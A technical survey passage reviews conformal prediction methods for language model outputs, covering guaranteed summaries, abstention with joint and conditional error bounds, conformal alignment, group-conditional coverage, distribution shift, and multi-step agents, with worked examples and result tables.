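Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, reverse the guarantee. They summarize a document by deleting its less important sentences, and guarantee that the summary keeps at least a share β of the important ones with probability at least 1 − α. A language model scores each sentence's importance, and the calibration documents have labels marking the important sentences.

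A calibration document's score is the highest threshold that still keeps at least a fraction β of its important sentences. Suppose a document has five important sentences, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. If β = 80%, the summary has to keep four of them, so the document's score is 0.5. Keeping the whole document omits nothing, while raising the threshold risks omitting important sentences, so the calibrated threshold comes from the low end of the document scores. With 100 calibration documents and α = 20%, it is the 20th smallest score.

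With these settings, the guarantee held but the summaries were long. Transcripts of company earnings calls had about 46 sentences on average, only 10% of them important. Even with the best scoring model, the method removed 37% of the sentences, leaving about 29. In doctor-patient conversations, it removed 14%, but the labels marked 81% of the sentences there as important.

Kuwahara and colleagues also asked a language model directly for summaries that keep a given share of the important content. These were much shorter, but only 55% to 70% of them kept enough, against a target of 80%. When a language model instead rewrote the extracted sentences, the summaries were as short as the direct ones and kept more of the important content, but the guarantee no longer applied.

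Importance depends on the reader. A doctor and a hospital administrator may want different information from the same notes, so Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that each label their own calibration documents.

Guaranteeing truth and completeness together is harder, because raising the threshold to remove false claims can also remove true ones. In the table of five claims, removing the false claim C requires a threshold of at least 0.70, while keeping the true claim D requires one below 0.60. No threshold does both, so it would take a better score that ranks D above C.

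The guarantee for summaries also depends on having the document. Its sentences form a complete list, like the options on a multiple-choice exam, so every important sentence is available to select. A model's answer to an open-ended question may leave out important facts, and no choice of threshold can add them.

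## Can the guarantee cover the decision to answer instead of a set of answers?

A prediction set leaves the final choice to the reader. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) ran the sampling method of Quach and colleagues on trivia questions with LLaMA-2-13B, and more than 40% of the sets held at least four distinct answers. When the question was the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the right name, "chicken ranch", and three versions of a wrong one, such as "miss monas".

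Someone who has to act on the result may prefer a system that gives one answer or none. The model writes an answer, and the system assigns it a confidence score and shows it only if the score reaches a calibrated threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by replying "I don't know".

With abstention, the system needs only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't have to list alternatives. Abstaining is also a safe option for every prompt, much like the "everything else" label in CPQ. But calibration still needs an admission function to determine which answers were right.

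### Two error rates

"At most 10% errors" can mean two things for a system that sometimes abstains. The joint error is the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer. The conditional error is the share of given answers that are wrong. The joint error equals the conditional error times the share of prompts answered.

Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 prompts and gets 10 of those 20 wrong. Its joint error, the share of all prompts that it answers incorrectly, is 10%. This meets a 10% target, even though half of its answers are wrong. A system that answers all 100 prompts and gets 10 wrong has the same joint error.

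Xu and colleagues consider the conditional error more useful, because users can see whether the system has answered and want to know how far to trust the answer. The joint error is a reasonable target for an operator who counts total harm, such as the number of wrong recommendations per thousand patients.

Conditional error is harder to control. A higher threshold can only remove answers, so the number of wrong answers never rises, and neither does the joint error. The conditional error is a ratio, and a higher threshold lowers both its numerator and its denominator. Here is an example with 100 prompts:

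| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Joint error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 16 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 4% | 20% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 29 right answers and only one wrong one, so the remaining answers are less reliable. This can happen if the model is most confident about popular misconceptions. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system gets more cautious, so it applies directly to the joint error (how often the system answers and is wrong) but not to the ratio of wrong answers to all answers given.

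The conditional error also takes more data to measure, because only the answered calibration prompts count. A user needs at least 59 answered prompts with no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that this error is at most 5%. A system that answers one prompt in five would need about 300 calibration prompts to get that many.

### Conformal abstention: a bound on the joint error

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence by how consistent a model's answers are. In the experiments, the model gives its main answer with randomness switched off, then ten more answers with randomness on. The same model then judges how many of the ten match the main answer.

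They count matches in two ways. For the match count, they compare the main answer with each of the others separately, which gives a whole number from 0 to 10. For the expected match count, they use a single prompt to ask the model for the number of matches, then average the possible replies, weighted by the model's probability for each. The expected match count can take values such as 7.3, which allows a finer threshold, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

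The system answers if the count reaches the threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold, using a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or no answer. With 99 calibration prompts and a 10% target, this method allows up to nine wrong answers on those prompts, whether the system answers all 99 or only 18.

If the prompts are exchangeable, the joint error is then at most α on average over calibration sets. The proof works because the threshold never changes the answer. Raising it can make the system withhold an answer, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0 if the answer was wrong and leaves it at 0 if the answer was right.

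The tests ran Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, on trivia questions and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. The table shows results for the largest calibration sets, which had 800 trivia questions and 3,200 puzzles. The last column is the average joint error divided by the average share answered.

| Dataset and target | Confidence score | Prompts answered | Joint error | Conditional error |
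|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Probability of the answer | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | none given |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 89% | 14.2% | 16% |

On the puzzles, where answers can be long, counting matches worked much better than using the answer's probability. On the trivia questions, the stricter target reduced the share answered using the expected match count from 89% to 35%. The remaining answers were wrong slightly more often, but with only 200 test questions, this difference could be due to chance.

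With the plain match count, the system answered no questions at the 10% target. Even when all ten extra answers had to match, the joint error was apparently still above 10%, so the only threshold that passed was one no answer could reach.

A small calibration set has the same effect. With a 5% target and 10 or 15 calibration prompts, the system abstained on everything. Even with no wrong answers, (0 + 1)/(n + 1) is above 5% until n, the number of calibration prompts, reaches 19.

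#### Checking the match rule

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also checked by hand how well their rule judged correctness on 100 answers from each dataset. The rule counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half the words of the reference answer. It made no mistakes on trivia but 13 on the puzzles. For the puzzles, they therefore had the model rate the similarity of answer and reference from 0 to 10 and counted ratings of at least 7 as correct, which reduced the mistakes to four.

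Their bound adds the rate of false acceptances to the measured error, as in the earlier bound for judged prediction sets. They put this rate at 5 percentage points for the puzzles, so when the measured joint error is 3.5%, the true error could be as high as 8.5%, above the 5% target.

They calibrate the match threshold and the abstention threshold separately. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting both at once on a single calibration set. That would save data, but a looser match rule lowers the measured error, so the method would still need human verdicts to keep the rule from becoming too lenient.

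#### Versions with high confidence

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions that hold with 95% probability for the calibration set in use. With ten calibration prompts and no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error is about 26%, so a system with a 10% target should abstain on everything. Yet on the puzzles, one of the three versions answered about 80% of prompts, and another answered almost all of them with a joint error of 12.3%, so the code may not match the stated bounds.

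### Conformal alignment: controlling the share of wrong answers in a batch

Conformal alignment, a method from Gui and colleagues, takes a batch of finished answers and selects which ones to use without further checks. They call an answer "aligned" if it meets a standard set by the user, such as agreement with an expert's report. The method bounds the false discovery rate, the average share of unaligned answers among those selected from a batch.

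They use some of the labelled prompts to train a small model that predicts whether an answer is aligned, and the rest for calibration. Each new answer then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

Suppose three of 99 calibration prompts have wrong answers with predicted scores at least as high as the new answer's. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 0.04. A low p-value means wrong answers rarely score that high.

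A p-value cutoff alone would limit only the joint error. To limit the share of wrong answers among those selected, the method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many statistical tests at once. It sorts the batch's m p-values from lowest to highest and selects the first k answers, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.

This is easier to follow as an estimate. If the cutoff is p, a batch of m answers should contain at most about m × p wrong answers that pass it. Dividing by k gives the estimated share of wrong answers among those selected. Take ten new answers with p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.31:

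| Answers selected | Highest p-value among them | Estimated wrong answers | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 7 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 21% |

With a 10% target, the method selects five answers. Selecting eight, nine or all ten would also exceed the target.

The theorem requires each new prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, given the rest of the batch, but it doesn't require the trained predictor to be accurate.

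#### What the false discovery rate hides

The false discovery rate is close to the conditional error but not identical, because an empty selection counts as an error rate of zero. A system can therefore meet the target partly by selecting nothing from many batches. In a batch of one, the share of wrong answers is 1 if the system selects a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate is exactly the joint error. Conformal alignment therefore suits a hospital that processes hundreds of X-rays at a time better than a chatbot that handles one question at a time.

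Gui and colleagues explain why statisticians prefer this definition to the ratio of expected wrong selections to expected selections. If every answer in the population is wrong, that ratio is 100% for any rule that ever selects anything, so no such rule can control it.

#### Results on trivia and X-rays

The trivia tests used batches of 500 questions. Gui and colleagues measured power, the share of correct answers that the method releases. With LLaMA-2-13B, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, power was 50% at a 5% target, so the method released about 39% of all answers. With OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong about half the time, it released almost nothing at the same target. Both models met the target on average.

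A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct and release the answer if the reply is at least 95%. This missed the error target and released fewer of the correct answers, because the models were overconfident.

A few hundred labelled prompts were enough, and 500 worked almost as well as 2,000. The method also met its targets on chest X-ray reports, but with lower power. A report passed if at least 12 of its 14 extracted labels matched the radiologist's.

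Labeling errors affect this approach too. When asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret*, the model answered "Kit Kat Klub". The reference was "KitKat", and the word-overlap rule marked the answer wrong. The answer's score of 0.505 was above the selection threshold of 0.388, so a correct answer counted as a false discovery.

Selective generation with entailment labels judges answers by meaning instead of word overlap. Requiring the answer to entail the reference ensures that it contains everything in the reference, while requiring the reference to entail the answer rules out unsupported details. Human labels are expensive, so people might label a sample and a trained model might label the rest. The error bound then has to account for answers that the labelling model wrongly accepts.

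### Bounding the conditional error directly

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the conditional error for a system that handles one prompt at a time. For each candidate threshold, its method (CIC) counts the calibration prompts the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate, usually the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit, and picks the loosest threshold whose limit is at most α.

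If a threshold lets the system answer 200 calibration prompts, it passes a single test with a 10% error target and 95% confidence only if at most 12 of the answers (6%) are wrong. To test K thresholds, the user must fix them in advance, and the theorem applies a Bonferroni correction to the failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then either finds no valid threshold or keeps the true conditional error at or below the target α. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent draws.

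They tested seven open models on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is how widely ten sampled answers vary in meaning. The table shows results for four of the models on TriviaQA, averaged over 100 random splits. The averages exclude runs where calibration failed.

| Model | Error without abstention | Conditional error, 10% target | Answered | Conditional error, 5% target | Answered | Failed calibrations, 5% target |
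|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 52% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 9.1% | 83% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 4.2% | 72% | none |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 8.8% | almost 100% | 4.0% | 62% | none |

These are the most encouraging figures for abstention, but the error rates are probably too low. In these figures, a three-billion-parameter model is right on 84% of questions when it gives one answer per question. In Azizi's tests on the same dataset, larger models had a correct answer among 50 samples for only 68% to 81% of questions. The two studies use different questions and prompts, but Dong and Shinnou also count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, which may let wrong answers through.

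The experiments also depart from the theorem. The code tries every calibration score as a threshold, uses δ instead of δ/K, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed sequence testing, but that procedure stops at the first failure, and their code continues. The results are evidence that the method works on these datasets, but they don't test the proven guarantee.

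The theorem counts a failed calibration as a success, which matters when failures are common. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a target error of 5%, calibration failed in 86 of 100 splits. In the 14 splits that produced a threshold, the average conditional error was 5.5%, slightly above the target.

### Choosing the share answered first

In the geometry-calibrated method of Xu and colleagues, the user sets the share of prompts to answer rather than an error rate. The threshold on the uncertainty score is an ordinary conformal quantile. If the user chooses 50%, the system answers between 50% and 50% + 1/(n + 1) of new prompts on average, assuming exchangeability and no ties.

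A second bound covers the chance that an answer is correct once the system has given it. It comes from Bayes' rule:

P(correct given answered) = P(answered given correct) × P(correct) / P(answered)

Suppose the model is right on 60% of prompts, and the system answers half of all prompts and keeps 75% of the correct answers. Then 90% of the answers it gives are correct (0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5).

The bound on the share answered holds exactly, but the bound on correctness is weaker than presented. The formula uses the model's accuracy on the calibration prompts as if it were the true accuracy. With 100 calibration prompts, an observed accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, which alone could move the 90% in the example to 82% or 98%. The share of correct answers kept also comes from the calibration data. The proof still has this gap, although Xu and colleagues found that the results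 exceeded both bounds at a wide range of thresholds on one dataset of simple factual questions.

The paper's larger contribution is its confidence score. Parts of a language model called MLP blocks store much of its factual knowledge. The method measures how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal representation, how far the representation turns from layer to layer, and whether it points in a direction typical of correct answers. A small trained model turns these measurements into the score. The method requires access to the language model's internals and many labelled prompts. Half of each dataset served as a reference set and 30% as training data, leaving 10% each for calibration and testing.

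Across six datasets, which included search questions, common misconceptions and school mathematics, an average of 75.0% of the system's answers were correct, the best result among the methods compared. The system answered between 10% and 90% of the questions in these tests. The advantage shrank as it answered more, because a system that answers every question is only as accurate as the underlying model.

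### What a weak confidence score costs

The confidence score largely determines how many prompts a system can answer. Consider a model that is wrong on 30% of prompts, and ignore sampling error:

| Confidence score | Most prompts answered with 10% joint error | Most prompts answered with 10% conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33% | none |
| Perfect ranking | 80% | 78% |

With random scores, the system can meet the joint target by answering a random third of prompts, but 30% of those answers are wrong. No threshold can lower that error rate, so a system with a conditional target can't answer any prompts. With a perfect score, the system can give all the correct answers and a few wrong ones and still meet either target.

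Common scores are often closer to random than to perfect. When Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.44 on misconceptions, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.75 on science questions. Their own score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Training a calibrator on the existing scores didn't reliably improve them, which suggests that the new measurements in Xu and colleagues' score added information.

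A valid rule can therefore be nearly useless. Vicuna-13B was wrong on 35% of the CommonsenseQA questions. At a 10% target, Dong and Shinnou's method kept its conditional error at 7.1%, but the system answered only 13% of questions. In the few successful calibrations at the 5% target, it answered 4%. Results need to include the share of questions answered alongside the error rate. Judged by error rate alone, Vicuna-13B would look more reliable than Qwen2.5-14B, which had a conditional error of 9.2% at the 10% target but answered 87% of questions.

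Training may help a model judge which problems it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the quality of these decisions from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, without reducing the model's ability to solve problems. Fine-tuning it only on the correct decisions left it with 13% of its original performance. Neither approach comes with a conformal guarantee, and training changes the model's answers, so an operator would have to recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

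## Does an average guarantee hold for this prompt, this topic or this conversation?

A system that covers 99% of easy prompts and 81% of equally common hard ones averages 90% coverage. If hard prompts become 80% of the total, average coverage falls to about 85% with the same model and threshold.

Classification has this problem too. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold on 16 exam subjects together. With Llama-2-7B, coverage was too high for professional medicine and too low for clinical knowledge.

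### No method can promise 90% for every prompt

Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for each prompt. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that only uninformative sets can achieve this without further assumptions about the data.

Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every prompt, whatever the data look like. Take a question nobody has asked before, such as who designed a certain village hall, and an absurd answer, "a giraffe". Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that "a giraffe" is the right answer to this question and a few nearly identical ones. The calibration set almost certainly contains none of these questions, so it is the same in both worlds and the method returns the same set of answers. In the second world, that set has to contain "a giraffe" at least 90% of the time, so it must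 do so in ours too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general result as a theorem: if inputs never repeat, every possible answer must be in the set with at least 90% probability. On a four-option question, the set would hold at least 3.6 options on average, and in free text it would contain nearly everything anyone could write.

Questions that recur often are an exception, because each can have its own calibration data. Assuming that similar prompts behave similarly would also rule out the giraffe world, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

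A weaker guarantee would require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of prompts. One crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group containing 10% of prompts, that group's miss rate would be 0.5%/10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because a group can be any collection of prompts. Practical methods therefore need a list of groups, or some other restriction, in advance.

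### Why free text makes it worse

Exam questions differ in difficulty but share a format and a standard of correctness. A chatbot gets requests as varied as a date, a biography and a diet plan, and the same threshold has to work for all of them.

Differences in answer length alone can make an average guarantee inaccurate for individual answers. Suppose each claim that remains after filtering has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then free of errors 95% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims 82% of the time. If the two lengths are equally common, the average is 88%, which is too low for the short answers and too high for the long ones.

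The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this for claim filtering, and the usual ranking argument then applies within each group. But each group needs its own labelled answers. With eight topics, 100 biographies per topic and 20 claims per biography, people would have to check 16,000 claims. A multiple-choice exam already comes with an answer key. Rare groups are the hardest to handle. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), which also handles overlapping groups, bounds the coverage error, but the bound grows as a group gets rarer and as the number of groups rises.

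### Cherian and colleagues: chosen groups and a stated confidence

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends claim filtering so that the guarantee holds within groups the user chooses, such as medical topics or sources of questions, even when the groups overlap. It builds on a general method from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023).

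As in ordinary claim filtering, the score of a calibration answer is the confidence of its most confident false claim. Instead of one threshold, they fit a formula that adds up a contribution from each group the prompt belongs to. With a 10% error rate, the fit minimises this cost over all answers:

- 0.9 × (score − threshold) if the score is above the threshold
- 0.1 × (threshold − score) otherwise

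If ten scores in a group of 100 answers are above the group's threshold, raising that threshold by a tiny amount d reduces the loss by 10 × 0.9d for those ten and increases it by 90 × 0.1d for the rest. The two amounts are equal, so the loss is at its minimum exactly when 10% of the group's scores are above the threshold. The same balance holds for every group at once.

The fit should also include the new prompt, but its score is unknown. The method tries every possible value for that score, refits the formula each time, and uses the highest value that doesn't exceed its own fitted threshold. A little randomness makes the coverage in each group exactly 90%, on average over calibration sets.

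#### Letting the level vary

Filtering an answer to meet a fixed 90% guarantee can leave almost nothing to read. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. Ordinary filtering at 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while an alternative method with a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

They choose this level separately for each prompt. For each answer in a separate set, they find the strictest level that would have kept at least 70% of its claims. They then learn to predict that level from features of the prompt and the response. The user sees the shortened answer with a stated probability that it contains no false claims.

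This is only useful if the stated probabilities are accurate, so the method also treats ranges of stated probability as groups. For example, among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% should be free of errors. In a simulation that replaced these groups with a single overall group, the stated probabilities were unrelated to the true ones.

They also train the confidence score itself, by searching for the mixture of four existing scores that lets the filter keep the most claims.

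#### Results on medical answers and biographies

The medical test used several thousand health questions, with 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 random splits. With the probability level fixed at 90%, the trained score raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. When the level could vary, the method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. The stated probabilities then ranged from 50% to 85%, and the observed rates matched them closely.

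At the lower end of that range, half the answers contain a false claim, and the reader can't tell from the number which claim is false. The reader can at least see that the risk is high, which an overall average can't show. The labels are also weak, because GPT-3.5 itself judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and many of the reference answers came from language models.

For the second test, Cherian and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped them by monthly page views. They counted a biography as covered if at most three false claims remained after filtering, because the confidence scores were too poor for a stricter standard to leave much text. With one threshold for everyone, coverage varied with popularity. With their method, it stayed close to 90% in every group, because the filter kept more claims about famous people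 and fewer about obscure ones. The least-viewed group made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies.

Adding more groups makes the guarantee more specific, but it slows the computation and can reduce the number of claims kept. Someone also has to identify the right groups beforehand.

### Rescaling scores for each prompt

Rubashevskii and colleagues adjust for differences between prompts without naming groups. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict how much uncertainty the filter can allow in a claim from that kind of prompt. They then divide each claim's uncertainty score by the prediction for its prompt and calibrate a single threshold on these ratios, using data that the network wasn't trained on.

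Suppose the network predicts a safe limit of 0.2 for a question about a landmark and 0.5 for one about an invention, and the calibrated threshold is 0.9. The filter removes landmark claims with an uncertainty above 0.18 and invention claims with an uncertainty above 0.45.

The proven guarantee is still only an average over all prompts. It holds however poor the network's predictions are, and good predictions only make coverage more even. The test used 300 long answers in each of eight categories, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-12B with an 80% target, averaged over 100 random splits. The last two methods need to know each prompt's category.

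| Category | One threshold | Rescaled by prompt | Separate thresholds | Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average distance from target, all eight categories | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

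On average across splits, rescaling removed nearly all of the unevenness between categories. But a user calibrates only once, and rescaling's results varied more from split to split than a single threshold's did. The root-mean-square error for one category in one split accounts for both the average error and this variation. Rescaling lowered it from about 7.7 points to 5.9 with Gemma, but raised it slightly, from 5.3 points to 5.8, with Mistral-7B, where a single threshold was less uneven to begin with. Part of this error comes from the small test sets, which had about 90 answers per category, but both methods used the same sets.

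The filter also removed roughly 80% to 92% of the claims in every category, leaving fewer than five per answer on average. The rescaling moved losses from one category to another without reducing them much compared with a single threshold. The test compared coverage only across broad categories, so it doesn't show whether coverage is as good for obscure artworks as for famous ones.

### New topics after calibration

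The guarantees discussed so far assume that new prompts come from the same mix as the calibration prompts. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on one exam subject and tested on another, coverage fell from 90% to about 83%.

Guarantees for each group help if only the mix of groups changes. If coverage is 90% for each topic, it is 90% for any mix of those topics. Cherian and colleagues' method can handle this kind of shift, but the user has to specify the possible changes in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that users rarely know these changes, and that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets too large to be useful. A topic with no calibration examples still has no guarantee.

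#### Reweighting the calibration prompts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate how a batch of new prompts, which don't need answers, differs from the calibration prompts. They convert both sets to embeddings and train a classifier to tell them apart. Calibration prompts that resemble the new ones get higher weights.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 law questions and 20 medical ones, and the new prompts are half law and half medicine. Each law question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each medical question a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each subject's weights total 50. The method adds one infinite score with the largest weight, 2.5, to allow for the new prompt. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of 102.5, or 92.25.

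If the new prompts resemble only a handful of calibration prompts, those few get almost all the weight. If there are eight of them, equally weighted, the infinite score gets a ninth of the total weight. That is more than 10%, so the threshold is infinite, which is unworkable in free text.

Reweighting also assumes that prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores in both settings. If the scores differ, the guaranteed coverage drops by an amount that nobody can compute without answers to the new prompts.

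Lin and colleagues tested 16 models on all 272 pairs of exam subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. With ordinary calibration, several models had coverage below 90% in more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model, most where coverage had been worst, and made the prediction sets modestly larger. All the questions were multiple-choice, and Lin and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

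#### Declining unfamiliar prompts

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests each new prompt and declines to answer those that look unlike the calibration data. The test uses the same kind of p-value as conformal alignment, but counts the calibration prompts for which the model's uncertainty was at least as high as for the new one. If only one of 99 calibration prompts meets this condition, p is (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 0.02, and a system with a 5% cutoff declines to answer. A second version counts only the calibration prompts whose prediction sets contained the right answer.

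The method needs no information about the shift, not even a batch of new prompts. But it detects only prompts that make the model unusually uncertain, so it misses questions on a new topic that the model answers confidently but incorrectly.

Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on 13 other subjects, with an allowed error rate of 28%. In mathematics, 83% of the prediction sets missed the right answer. After the filter removed the uncertain questions, 15% of the remaining sets missed it. With the second version, most combinations of subjects had no misses, which is far below the allowed rate and suggests that the filter kept mainly easy questions. Like Lin and colleagues' results, these come from multiple-choice questions.

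The filter doesn't restore exchangeability either, because it removes uncertain prompts from the new data but not from the calibration data. If there was no shift, a 5% cutoff declines at most 5% of prompts, so a 10% error rate can rise to at most 10%/0.95, or about 10.5%, among those answered. No such bound holds when there is a shift.

### New models and new settings

Randomness in the model's answers doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The proof in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) treats everything between the prompt and the grade as one fixed random procedure. If the prompts are exchangeable and each goes through the same procedure independently, the results are exchangeable too, even if the tokens within an answer depend strongly on one another.

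A new model version or a different temperature changes the procedure. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's exam tests, changing the decoding settings cut average coverage from 90% to 64%. The methods for new topics offer little protection against such changes. Lin and colleagues' classifier uses only the prompts, which haven't changed, so the weights and the list of old scores stay the same. SConU would detect a model that had become less certain, but not one that had become overconfident.

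The safe response is to recalibrate. On an exam, this means running the new model on the old questions and comparing its answers with the old key. In free text, the old prompts can be reused, but someone has to grade the new claims in the new model's answers.

A system can also loosen its threshold after each miss and tighten it slightly after each hit. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), such online methods work under any distribution shift, but guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream of prompts. A system could meet a 90% coverage target by returning every option nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. It also has to find out whether each set contained a correct answer, which few chatbot users report. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requests the correct label for some inputs instead of making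 a prediction, so it needs an expert on call but no feedback from users.

### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the model's answers influence the next prompt. If the model names the wrong drug in its first answer, the user may then ask about that drug's dose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents, which take a series of actions, cause their own distribution shift in this way. It lists conformal guarantees for this setting as an open problem, and notes that calibrating each step separately guarantees nothing about the whole series.

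Misses add up over the steps, as they do over the tokens of an answer. A more direct approach is to treat the whole interaction as one calibration example. *ENCP* (2026) does this for agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building. It records the worst score of any correct action on each calibration journey, then computes the threshold from these scores in the usual way. With a 90% target, the probability that the set contains the correct action at every step of a new journey is at least 90%. The steps can depend on each other and the journeys can differ in length, but the journeys must be exchangeable. Coverage met the target on journeys from the same mix as the calibration data, but fell in buildings that the data didn't include.

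Other work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same idea to different tasks:

- *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into formal logic one piece at a time, and calibrates on whole sequences in which every earlier piece is correct.
- *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) bounds the average share of wrong forecasts per dialogue among those the system chooses to make. A dialogue with no forecasts counts as having no errors.
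- *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) bounds the average loss over an agent's complete run, including its searches and tool calls, provided that the loss changes in only one direction as the threshold moves.

Conf-Gen's web tests also graded whole attempts at a task, though its guarantee is that at least one attempt succeeds. The closest case in free text is probably Cheung and colleagues' method, which cuts off a solution at the first doubtful step. The solution's steps can depend on each other in any way, but the model writes them all without interruption from a user.

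A live conversation is harder because the threshold can change what happens next. If the system declines to answer the third question, the user rephrases it or gives up, and the recorded calibration conversation doesn't show what would have followed. An accurate test would have to replay every conversation at every candidate threshold, with real or simulated users. *ENCP* likewise acknowledges that the journeys change when an operator steps in to help.

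An operator can't observe coverage during use either, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer at every step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage from the share of runs in which the system asks a human for help, which is easy to count. The two rates can differ widely, since a confident agent may make mistakes without asking for help.

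Whole-conversation calibration also needs far more grading. For 100 conversations of ten turns each, graders must check 1,000 answers to get 100 calibration scores.
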